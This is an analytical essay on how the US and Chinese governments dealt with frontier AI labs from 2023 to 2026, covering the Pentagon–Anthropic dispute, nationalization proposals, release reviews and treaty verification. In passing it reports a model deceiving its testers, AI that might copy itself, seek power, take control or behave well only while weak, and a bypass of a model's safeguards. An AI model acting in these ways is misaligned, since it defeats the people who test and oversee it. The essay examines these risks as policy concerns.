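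For a few months in 2023, some heads of government warned about AI much as the lab leaders did. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament in September. In October Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, warned that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, though he added that people need not lose sleep over it yet. Neither Britain nor the European Union was a leading contender in the race between states, so their leaders risked little by giving such warnings.

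The United States and China acknowledged the risk of misalignment in writing in November 2023, when both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The declaration, agreed by 28 countries and the EU, recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It mentioned problems of control and of alignment with human intent, so it covers misalignment as well as misuse. But it didn't commit any signatory to slow down, and a government could sign it merely to take part in international talks on AI.

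President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is more specific, and its definition of powerful models includes those that could escape human control or oversight through deception. American officials wrote a fear of misalignment into a rule that companies had to follow until the next administration revoked it.

Vice President JD Vance made the change of mood clear in Paris on 11 February 2025, at the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley. He told the other governments that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities instead of its safety, and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. Vance did warn of some dangers, including authoritarian governments using AI for surveillance and military power.

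Three months later, Vance told *The New York Times* in an interview that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings, in one of which a misaligned AI kills everyone. Asked whether the government might have to stop development, he wondered whether China would stop too, and what would happen to Americans if it did not. His answer is very close to the one the cadets at West Point gave David Chalmers, and to Amodei's in November 2026. A politician can believe warnings about misalignment and still fear a rival country more, so Vance did not necessarily think misalignment was nonsense.

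American policymakers also remained interested in the technical problem of controlling AI. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, but it recommends research into how AI models work and how to control them. According to the plan, nobody fully understands why a model produces a particular answer, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. This gives armed forces a good reason to want controllable AI, whether or not their leaders fear that it could cause human extinction.

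### What Chinese officials mean by control

Chinese officials have talked more consistently about keeping AI under control. In July 2023, China's ambassador told the United Nations Security Council that the world must keep AI from becoming a runaway horse. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, released that October, calls for AI to remain under human control at all times.

The clearest official text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024. Its possible future dangers include AI that obtains resources by itself, copies itself, seeks power and tries to take control from people, all of which also concern alignment researchers. But the framework is only guidance, and this passage is a small part of it. Most of the document covers nearer problems such as bias, data leaks and harmful content.

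Senior leaders have been less specific. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said of AI at Davos that a driver cannot accelerate confidently without being sure of the brakes. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems.

These statements are hard to interpret, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Calling a technology "controllable" may mean that people can shut it down, that foreigners cannot cut off access to it, or that it never produces criticism of the Communist Party. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require its output to uphold "core socialist values". The officials who enforce these rules certainly worry about how AI systems behave, but their main concern is the content that Chinese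 citizens see.

Chinese scientists have been blunter. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese experts joined Western colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, in proposing red lines for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Their statement is good evidence that China's leaders have access to the argument about misalignment, but it doesn't show whether they accept it.

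### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Ferguson collects several statements by American officials from the first half of 2026, and they mostly express fears other than misalignment. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned about a rival's lead, saying that it would be "game over" if the United States did not win in AI. He also warned about misuse, describing the ultimate threat as somebody using biological data to produce something ten times worse than Covid. In January, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced a plan to create an "AI-first" fighting force, which suggests that he saw AI mainly as a source of military strength.

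President Trump had his best opportunity to respond to the fear of misalignment in September, when the heads of the leading labs were asking for a slower pace. The day after Amodei's essay, reporters asked him whether the industry should slow down. According to The Times of Israel, he answered that "very negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen", and that "whoever wins AI wins". CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quotes him as saying the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT".

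On 29 September, the day after OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and described a contest with China in which there would be no second place. The US and China had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but according to Rugaber and colleagues, Trump saw no reason to cooperate much while America was ahead. ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026) reports that he also rejected any global attempt to regulate AI.

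Trump did sign a voluntary accord with six AI companies that day. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei thought it encouraged steps similar to the outside evaluators he had proposed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more critical, writing that the terms amounted to the companies pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and policing themselves. An official can approve of audits without fearing misalignment, so the accord doesn't show that Trump feared it.

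China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called in 2026 for more research into the potential risks of frontier technologies and for special protection of national strategic assets. Ferguson reads this as the understandable insecurity of a country that expects the United States to reach AGI first. Chen's wording could include misalignment but does not single it out, and protecting national assets sounds more like a defence against spies and saboteurs.

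All of this is evidence of what officials want others to hear. Investors and voters were listening to Trump, and Chinese diplomats were trying to win over countries that resent American dominance. Surveys about AI risk usually cover researchers or the public, so they provide little evidence of what a president or a Politburo member privately believes.

### Why officials might discount accidents

Most officials have spent their careers on weapons, trade and hostile governments, and they see AI as a mixture of the three. A faulty missile may kill its crew, but it does not make plans of its own, as a misaligned AI might. Someone who thinks of AI as they would a missile will expect engineers to fix faults as they appear, and will believe that delaying for safety helps the enemy.

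The Manhattan Project gives little reassurance, because it suggests that a wartime government may accept an informal answer to a question about everyone's survival. Shulman and Armstrong point out that the formal study of whether a test could ignite the atmosphere came too late to protect anyone.

Politicians may also have less direct knowledge of misalignment. Jain's team saw GPT-6.1 Astra deceive people in tests. A president hears about such tests from advisers, some of whom think the companies exaggerate, and hears about China from intelligence agencies every day. The US government mostly buys frontier models from companies, so it has rarely had to decide whether to shelve one of its own.

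Voters could push elected leaders towards caution. Ferguson cites polling in which 60 per cent of Trump's voters were worried about AI's rapid development and almost 80 per cent wanted more regulation. But many of them may be worried about jobs, electricity bills or their children, and a politician could satisfy them without doing anything about misalignment.

### Why autocrats might be more careful

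The opposite argument is that state leaders have reason to fear misalignment because it threatens their power. A government may tolerate pollution or unsafe cars for decades, but it reacts quickly to anything that might weaken its control. A misaligned AI resembles a very capable subordinate who does not obey. Dictators have long feared such subordinates, and many have divided their armies and set one security service to watch another. On this view, rulers who distrust popular generals should also be slow to trust an AI that is cleverer than all of them.

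The Soviet Union provides some evidence that even an autocracy in an arms race may refuse to hand its most important decision to a machine. In his 2009 history *The Dead Hand*, the journalist David Hoffman describes how Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system that would launch a nuclear counterattack if the leadership was dead. They rejected it and built one that left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker. In November 2024, Biden and Xi likewise agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

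Both examples, however, concern command of weapons, which leaders can protect with a simple rule about who may fire. No rule that simple protects against misalignment, because the danger can arise while an AI system is doing ordinary research. A leader could keep every missile under human command and still order scientists to build superintelligence as fast as possible.

An autocrat's fear of disobedience could also lead him to trust AI too much, because a system that behaves perfectly in tests may seem loyal. If it behaved well only while it was weak, as Shulman and Armstrong feared, a ruler who had replaced his officials with it would have removed the people who might have stopped it.

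A dictator may also be the last to hear that something is wrong. Before the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, Soviet specialists knew that its type of reactor had dangerous features, but the operators were not properly warned. A scientist who must tell a dictator that the national project's AI is deceiving its testers has strong reasons to soften the news. Companies suppress bad news too, but Coxon could resign from Anthropic and accuse it in public.

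China's conduct does not fully fit either argument. Its officials check whether chatbots follow the party line before the public can use them. They have also let Chinese companies publish the weights of some of the world's best open models, which anyone can copy and run beyond the party's control. A government would probably allow this if it saw AI mainly as an industry, with censorship as its main safety problem, but probably not if it deeply feared misalignment.

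The claim that autocrats are more cautious is therefore plausible but unproven, as is Emery-Xu and colleagues' expectation that democracies care more about avoiding a disaster. In 2026 the sharpest visible disagreement was inside the United States. Amodei and Trump both knew about the Hugging Face attack and wanted America to stay ahead of China, but Amodei took the attack as a warning of what more capable agents would do, while Trump still spoke of the dangers as things that would not happen.

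## 2026: how much control governments have taken over private labs

Months before Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slower pace, the two men fought over whether a company may restrict how the armed forces use its AI. Tomasik and Bostrom had expected the American government to take over a private lab once its work became important enough, and Aschenbrenner expected a government project to begin by 2028. The dispute was an early test of those forecasts. The government first threatened to compel Anthropic to cooperate, then tried to cut it off.

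### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong, and neither side disputed most of its facts. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use.

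In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on Claude and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

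On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since they imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

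The last obstacle to a deal between Anthropic and the Pentagon was the analysis of bulk data on American citizens, according to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wanted to process commercial data such as location records and browsing histories. American agencies can often buy such data without a warrant, so a promise to obey the law would not have ruled out the analysis Anthropic objected to. Anthropic offered to let the NSA use its technology on classified material under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but the two sides did not agree in time.

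Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and others had up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

The ban on contractors was the more serious threat. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or up to $100 million a year. That was about 0.2 per cent of the company's annualised revenue, which was nearly $47 billion in May, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. But Anthropic told a court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC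 v. United States Department of War*.

Parts of the government still wanted Claude. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft agreement and wrote "we are very close here". In *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), Michael describes how defence leaders had realised that Anthropic was indispensable and that they might lose access to it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the armed forces were using Claude extensively in the Iran war. Some officials thought Anthropic was a big reason the United States was probably 6 to 12 months ahead of China in using AI for defence.

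In April the NSA and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Meanwhile, the Pentagon signed deals for classified AI work with Anthropic's competitors, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to International Business Times UK's *The Pentagon Signs 7 Tech Giants for Classified AI Deployment*. That spring, one agency was removing Anthropic's products while another was installing them, which would be hard to explain with a race model that treats the American government as a single player.

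### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She found that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon has deployed it. She also held that the Pentagon may buy AI from any supplier it likes. Michael replied that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The designation under the other law was still in force.

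A federal appeals court in Washington upheld that second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November, and the two sides had announced no settlement.

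Katsas's argument could apply to other labs. In California, the government conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. If so, Anthropic stood out because the Pentagon distrusted the people who ran it, and a later administration might distrust the people who run another lab.

The outcome so far fits the view of governments as customers better than the forecasts of takeover. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which Fischer and colleagues had found hard to imagine being applied to AI models in 2021, but then chose his other threat instead. He could do so because OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal at almost the same time as the break with Anthropic. Competition among suppliers had let Google leave Project Maven in 2018. Now it made punishing a supplier easier and gave the government better terms than it could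 have got from a single lab. A government can also get its way by playing labs off against each other, without merging them first.

### Public shares in place of a public project

The dispute also made nationalization an ordinary political topic. Altman remarked that AGI might be better as a government project, but his proposals to the administration were much smaller. According to Lichtenberg, he had been privately suggesting a government ownership stake, and in April he outlined a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share of the growth from AI. The labs were still privately owned in December.

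Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, said in June that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the frontier labs, and that he had been warning other executives about it for six months. He was worried about pressure from voters rather than the military, and thought that companies that boasted of replacing their workers with AI were strengthening the arguments of people like Senator Bernie Sanders.

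Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 2 June. It would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in shares, and put the shares into a public fund with votes and seats on company boards. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) puts the threshold for the tax at $200 million in annual sales. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion, enough for an annual dividend of $1,000 for every American. Paying that to about 340 million people would take $340 billion a year, nearly 5 per cent of the fund. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, so the money would have to come from profitable companies such as Google, or from selling shares.

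Three days after the announcement, Trump said that making the public a partner in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" and that his administration would look into it. He had already had the government take stakes in other companies. Lichtenberg cites a Cato Institute estimate that it held stakes in roughly 20 private companies, including the chipmaker Intel. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that nationalization would speed up the fusion of corporations and government, and that America might beat China but end up with Chinese-style social control.

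By the summer none of this had gone far. Sanders's bill had no cosponsors the day after he introduced it on 18 June, according to Columbia Gorge News. No national wealth fund existed, although Trump had ordered a plan for one in February 2025. OpenAI then suggested giving the government 5 per cent of the company, on the understanding that other labs would do the same. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*.

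The effect on the race would depend heavily on the size of the stake. A fund that owned half of every American lab would gain little when one of them beat another, so what the 2013 model calls enmity would be close to zero for the fund. A 5 per cent stake would not let it direct the labs' managers. If a half stake did, the fund would have no reason to let the labs cut corners to beat each other, though it might still want them to beat China.

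But even a 5 per cent stake would give the government a reason to want the company's value to rise. If a lab were worth $1 trillion, the government's stake would be worth $50 billion. If holding back a model then cut the lab's value by a tenth, the Treasury might lose $5 billion. Axios raises this conflict of interest, which is a good objection to giving shares to the same government that decides whether a model is safe to release.

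### Deciding when a model comes out

In 2026 the US government gained more influence over model releases than over ownership of the labs. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that asks some developers to voluntarily submit powerful models for government review 30 days before release. Ferguson recounts that Trump had postponed an earlier version in May because he thought it would get in the way of the US lead over China. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates models, had a budget of $10 million, less than a senior researcher at a top lab might earn.

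The government went further soon afterwards and had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* explains that officials believed they knew of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Amazon, whose cloud service hosts AI models, had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic thought the problem too limited to justify broad restrictions. Nobody had settled which agency could decide such a question, so cloud providers, labs, intelligence officials and White House staff improvised. Washington also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer, according to Tom's Hardware.

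The Cairo Review predicts that soft nationalization will proceed in three stages: required reporting, required permission, and defence work at secure sites. A formal takeover would come only if these stages failed or there was a crisis. By this account, the United States had put most of the first stage in place by mid-2026 and had improvised some of the second.

Three proposals before Congress in December would put parts of this control into law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They differ in how early the government could step in.

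| Proposal | What it adds or leaves out | When the government could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | When it finds a model dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before any advanced model comes out | Before every such release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for what models do to third parties without their developers' intent, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | During development |

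None of the three bills had become law by 4 December, and Trump could veto any that passed. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, a long time in a field where a lead lasts months.

If a regulator is slow or short of staff, a rule requiring its approval delays a model's release, while a power to block lets the release go ahead unless the regulator finds a fault in time. Neither rule would stop a lab from training a more capable model and using it internally to do AI research, which is where an intelligence explosion would begin. Of the three proposals, only the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit the pace of development.

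These proposals would let officials hold a lab back, a power that a state needs if it fears an accident. Hegseth wanted to make a lab supply something it had refused to supply, which a state needs more if it is racing. Another draft bill, by Senator Marsha Blackburn, mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. The Cairo Review treats this as early contingency planning, which seems right for a phrase in a draft.

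### What the Chinese state owns, and what it can order

Chinese officials can influence private companies without buying them. They can review a company's security, require it to register its models, decide which companies get state computing power and give informal instructions that are risky to ignore. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that a government with so many tools has less need to seize a lab.

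The Chinese state also buys shares. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which came with one of three board seats and much more influence than a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would give Washington. In January 2025 China set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. That year funds belonging to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu, now called Z.AI. In 2026 state investors also planned to take a stake in DeepSeek, which had become famous with money from its founder's hedge fund and without state investment.

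These investments could as easily preserve competition between labs as prepare for a single national project. City governments want successful companies of their own, and several public investors backing different labs will keep more competitors in the race than a merger would. A shareholding is also a poor measure of day-to-day control, since Beijing had great power over DeepSeek before it owned any of it.

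The limits of that power are mostly practical. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek could not get a training run to work on them, so it went back to Nvidia for training, and its next model came late. The best Chinese labs also depend on young engineers who could go elsewhere, open exchange with foreign researchers and the freedom to try unusual designs. According to the Cairo Review, a lab that answered mainly to bureaucrats would probably lose its best people and fall behind, even with privileged access to computing power.

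### Are states or labs the racers?

The argument for treating states as the racers is that they use the models and can restrict them. American forces used Claude in a war, and the NSA was reportedly using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. A Chinese planner who read this would have little reason to distinguish Anthropic from the American state, even while the two were fighting in court. For questions about espionage, sabotage or war, the planner's view matters more than the company's legal independence.

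But the labs still did much that their government had not asked for. Anthropic turned the Pentagon down and kept building more capable models. In September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, while the president was promising that nothing would slow the industry. The companies could not have slowed down against Washington's wishes if it had been setting the pace. The government's known interventions that year affected who could use finished models and when the public got them. In the 2013 model, the precautions that matter come earlier, while a team is building its AI, and American companies were still choosing those themselves.

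Ferguson's paper of June 2026 describes two simultaneous races, one between AI companies and one between superpowers, and this description fits the year's events better than an account of either race alone. He compares the companies to drug traffickers of the late 1950s and early 1960s, and the superpowers' race to the nuclear arms race of the same period. He argues that the two races are connected, so a détente between Washington and Beijing based on AI arms control would reduce the companies' need for what he calls "mafia-like behavior".

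The race between companies and the race between states affect each other. Leading the Future, a political group backed by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $125 million in a year. It argues that AI rules would help China gain superiority, using the race between states as a reason not to regulate the race between companies. A company's product can also change relations between governments. The Cairo Review reports that Mythos was the main reason a dialogue on frontier models was up for discussion when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May.

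Suppose the leading American lab is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and six months ahead of the best Chinese lab, and wants to spend four months on safety checks. If it does this alone, it falls two months behind its American rival. If the government requires every American lab to spend the same four months, the leader stays ahead of its American rival and is still two months ahead of the Chinese lab. But if the checks take eight months, the Chinese lab ends up two months ahead, unless China slows down as well. A government can therefore stop its own labs from racing each other, but unless other countries slow down too, it can do so only for as long as its lead over them lasts.

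Ferguson probably expects too much from détente alone. Détente would take away the companies' best argument against regulation and give a cautious government more time. But Altman and Musk set out in 2015 to beat Google, before either wrote to the other about China, and the labs would still compete for customers, researchers and investors if the superpowers made peace. Someone would also have to restrain the companies, which in the United States would take a law like the SAFE AI Act or an agreement among the companies themselves.

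## 2023 to 2026: agreement among a few states compared with agreement among many firms

Slowing the race would take an agreement among companies or among governments. In *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, Tomasik argues that a race among governments could be preferable to one among a dozen private developers. His argument depends on a small group finding it easier to compromise.

Arithmetic supports him. If each party to an agreement has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, and one cheat would ruin it, two governments would both comply 81 per cent of the time, but twelve developers would all comply only 28 per cent of the time. Each developer would have to be more than 98 per cent reliable for the twelve to match the two governments. The governments could each be only about 53 per cent reliable and still match twelve developers who were each 90 per cent reliable.

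The calculation leaves out whether anyone has the power to bind the parties. If all twelve developers are in one country, its legislature can restrain them with a single law, so their number hardly matters. But if two rival governments sign a treaty, no higher authority can enforce it.

| | Agreement among companies | Agreement among governments |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | About five leading American labs, plus Chinese labs and newcomers | The United States and China, plus countries that host or make chips |
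| Power to bind | Only companies that sign | Every company on a member's territory |
| Verification | Auditors may learn trade secrets | Inspectors may learn military secrets too |
| Enforcement | Courts, if the agreement is a lawful contract | Sanctions, withdrawal or force |
| Trust | Leaders quarrel, but staff move between labs | Armed rivals with few regular contacts |
| Speed | Hours or days for a pledge | Months or years for a treaty |

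### What companies promised

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models for dangers before releasing them. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies each promised to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. The signatories included China's Zhipu (now Z.AI) and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, so companies in different countries had agreed to stop under certain conditions. But each company set its own limit and judged for itself whether it had reached that limit.

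Elon Musk's xAI also signed. In July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without publishing a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, but the other signatories had no way to penalise it.

A careless lab can lead other labs to lower safety standards they would have preferred to keep. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety rules to allow itself to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that such commitments made little sense for one company while its competitors raced ahead.

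Companies can still stop quickly when they want to. OpenAI paused its most advanced training in September 2026 without waiting for anyone else to sign an agreement. But a lab that pauses cannot stop other labs from overtaking it.

### Why the labs cannot simply sign a contract

A contract among rival labs to delay their best products would be stronger than separate promises, but it looks very much like a violation of American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

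Good intentions are a poor defence for firms that agree not to compete. In the 1970s a national society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, reasoning that Congress, not the competitors, should decide whether competition in a field was harmful. Such agreements invite suspicion because companies that claim to cooperate on safety may be cooperating to do less about it. In 1969, for example, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back equipment that would reduce pollution.

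Labs can share safety research and testing methods with much less legal risk than they would face if they agreed to slow down. To agree on a slower pace, they would probably need the government's help. Congress could exempt such an agreement from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor "voluntary agreements" among competitors, which give them a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

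American companies could make a binding agreement without a treaty, but they could hardly do so without their government. Chinese labs would remain outside the agreement unless the Chinese government ordered them to follow it.

### What inspectors would have to see

A treaty could cover Chinese labs, but each government would have to check what the other was doing. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on the security site War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) compares this with the nuclear talks of 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, and on-site inspectors might also spy. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept rather than a scientific finding. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

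Daley then imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every large training run in advance and let a joint body monitor it. This would give each country warning of the other's progress, while both kept developing AI. It would work as follows:

1. Each country's laws require labs, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that are hard to falsify.
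2. A technical body run by both governments compares these records with lists of chips and other evidence.
3. If something does not match, the body asks for access to the site.
4. The governments have agreed beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one.

To tell whether a training run stayed below the threshold, the joint body might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data passes between them. It might even need details of the training work. A rival could use the same information to learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which data centres do secret work. Regular summaries could show how often a lab runs experiments. A rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

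Better monitoring can make agreement harder by raising fears of spying. A government with such fears will hand over less information, which leaves the other side less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the treaty then demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear. Daley recommends what he calls "filterability", which means that inspectors learn whether a country has complied and as little else as possible, and that the inspected country can confirm this. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods would work against a hostile state.

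Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic in their chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection. They put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses are so mixed that inspectors cannot check one without exposing the other. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the rest of a country's armed forces, whereas the same computers in an AI data centre may serve both hospitals and an intelligence agency. Their argument is strong against any treaty that requires inspectors to read a model's code and training data, but weaker against a limit on computing, because counting chips and measuring their use reveals less.

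### Whether inspectors would be in time

Daley warns that inspectors who discover a forbidden run after the model has been trained and copied provide "information, not a warning". How much time they have to catch a run before it finishes depends on the treaty's limit and the size of the hidden cluster. The table assumes H100 chips that can each do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40 per cent of that speed.

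| Chips in the hidden cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 20,000 | 35 hours | 145 days |

With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, inspectors would have nearly five months to notice an illegal run on 20,000 chips. A limit of 10²⁴ would leave them a day and a half, so they would need to find the cluster before the run began. Knowing where all the chips are is therefore much more important under a strict limit. Daley also wants checks during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that start with closer inspection or the loss of market access.

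Without using a secret cluster, a cheat could split a training run among several companies or countries, or find a more efficient method that achieved the forbidden result with a permitted amount of computing. Models can also gain new abilities without another large training run when their developers let them reason for longer.

Even perfect inspection would not give a government a reason to sign. As Daley points out, a country that expects a large enough lead to bring a lasting monopoly would weaken its own position by warning its rival. The agreement he describes suits countries that expect neither side to gain such a monopoly.

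### MIRI's treaty to stop the race

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 is meant for a case where winning the AI race would be a disaster. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop development towards superintelligence until people knew how to continue safely, but everyone could keep using today's safe applications.

The limit on new training runs, 10²⁴ operations, is about a twentieth of what outside researchers think GPT-4 needed in 2022. A lower limit of 10²³ would apply to further training of an existing model, since a developer could otherwise take a permitted model and keep improving it. Members would register their AI chips and move clusters above a threshold of 16 H100s into facilities that inspectors could monitor. This threshold fits the limit on new training runs, because a cluster just below it would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

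MIRI's draft would also restrict research, because scientists could otherwise keep finding ways to get more from the permitted computing power, and the limits would gradually lose their effect. The coalition would ban work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, and would protect employees who report violations.

Limits on research into new training methods would probably be the hardest part of an agreement to enforce. Chips come from a few factories, but a new training method may begin with two people at a whiteboard. Governments would also have to decide which ideas scientists may pursue, and many would resist this even if they accepted a limit on data centres.

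If a country seriously violated the agreement or refused to join, members could respond with trade restrictions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military force. Like the supporters of deterrence by sabotage, MIRI relies on the threat of attack, but in its proposal a coalition would make the threat under published rules. That should reduce misunderstandings, though attacking a nuclear power would still not be safe.

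MIRI says the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The United States would have to give up its lead, and its companies would lose much of the value of their investments. A government would accept this only if it feared misalignment more than it wanted to win the race, and in 2026 neither Trump nor Xi had shown that this was his view.

### Bostrom's company with foreign shareholders

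Nick Bostrom would let development continue. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that companies build AGI under government regulation while people and governments all over the world own shares in them. There might be one such company or several, and he does not say which would be better. He thinks this would be easier to arrange than an international project, because laws on property and companies already exist.

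In his fullest example, a single American company, "AGI Corp", sells several classes of shares. All earn profits, but a class A share carries one vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares. The company might reserve the others for founders and for citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI. Even rival powers could invest, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country.

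Suppose the company has 900 class A shares, 90 class B and 10 class C, which have equal rights to profits and together carry 11,800 votes. Chinese investors who own 200 class A shares would receive a fifth of the profits but have less than 2 per cent of the votes. The owners of the class C shares would receive 1 per cent of the profits and have 85 per cent of the votes. Bostrom gives the votes per share only as an illustration and would ideally like control to be widespread too. But a rival government that fears American domination would care much more about the votes than the dividends.

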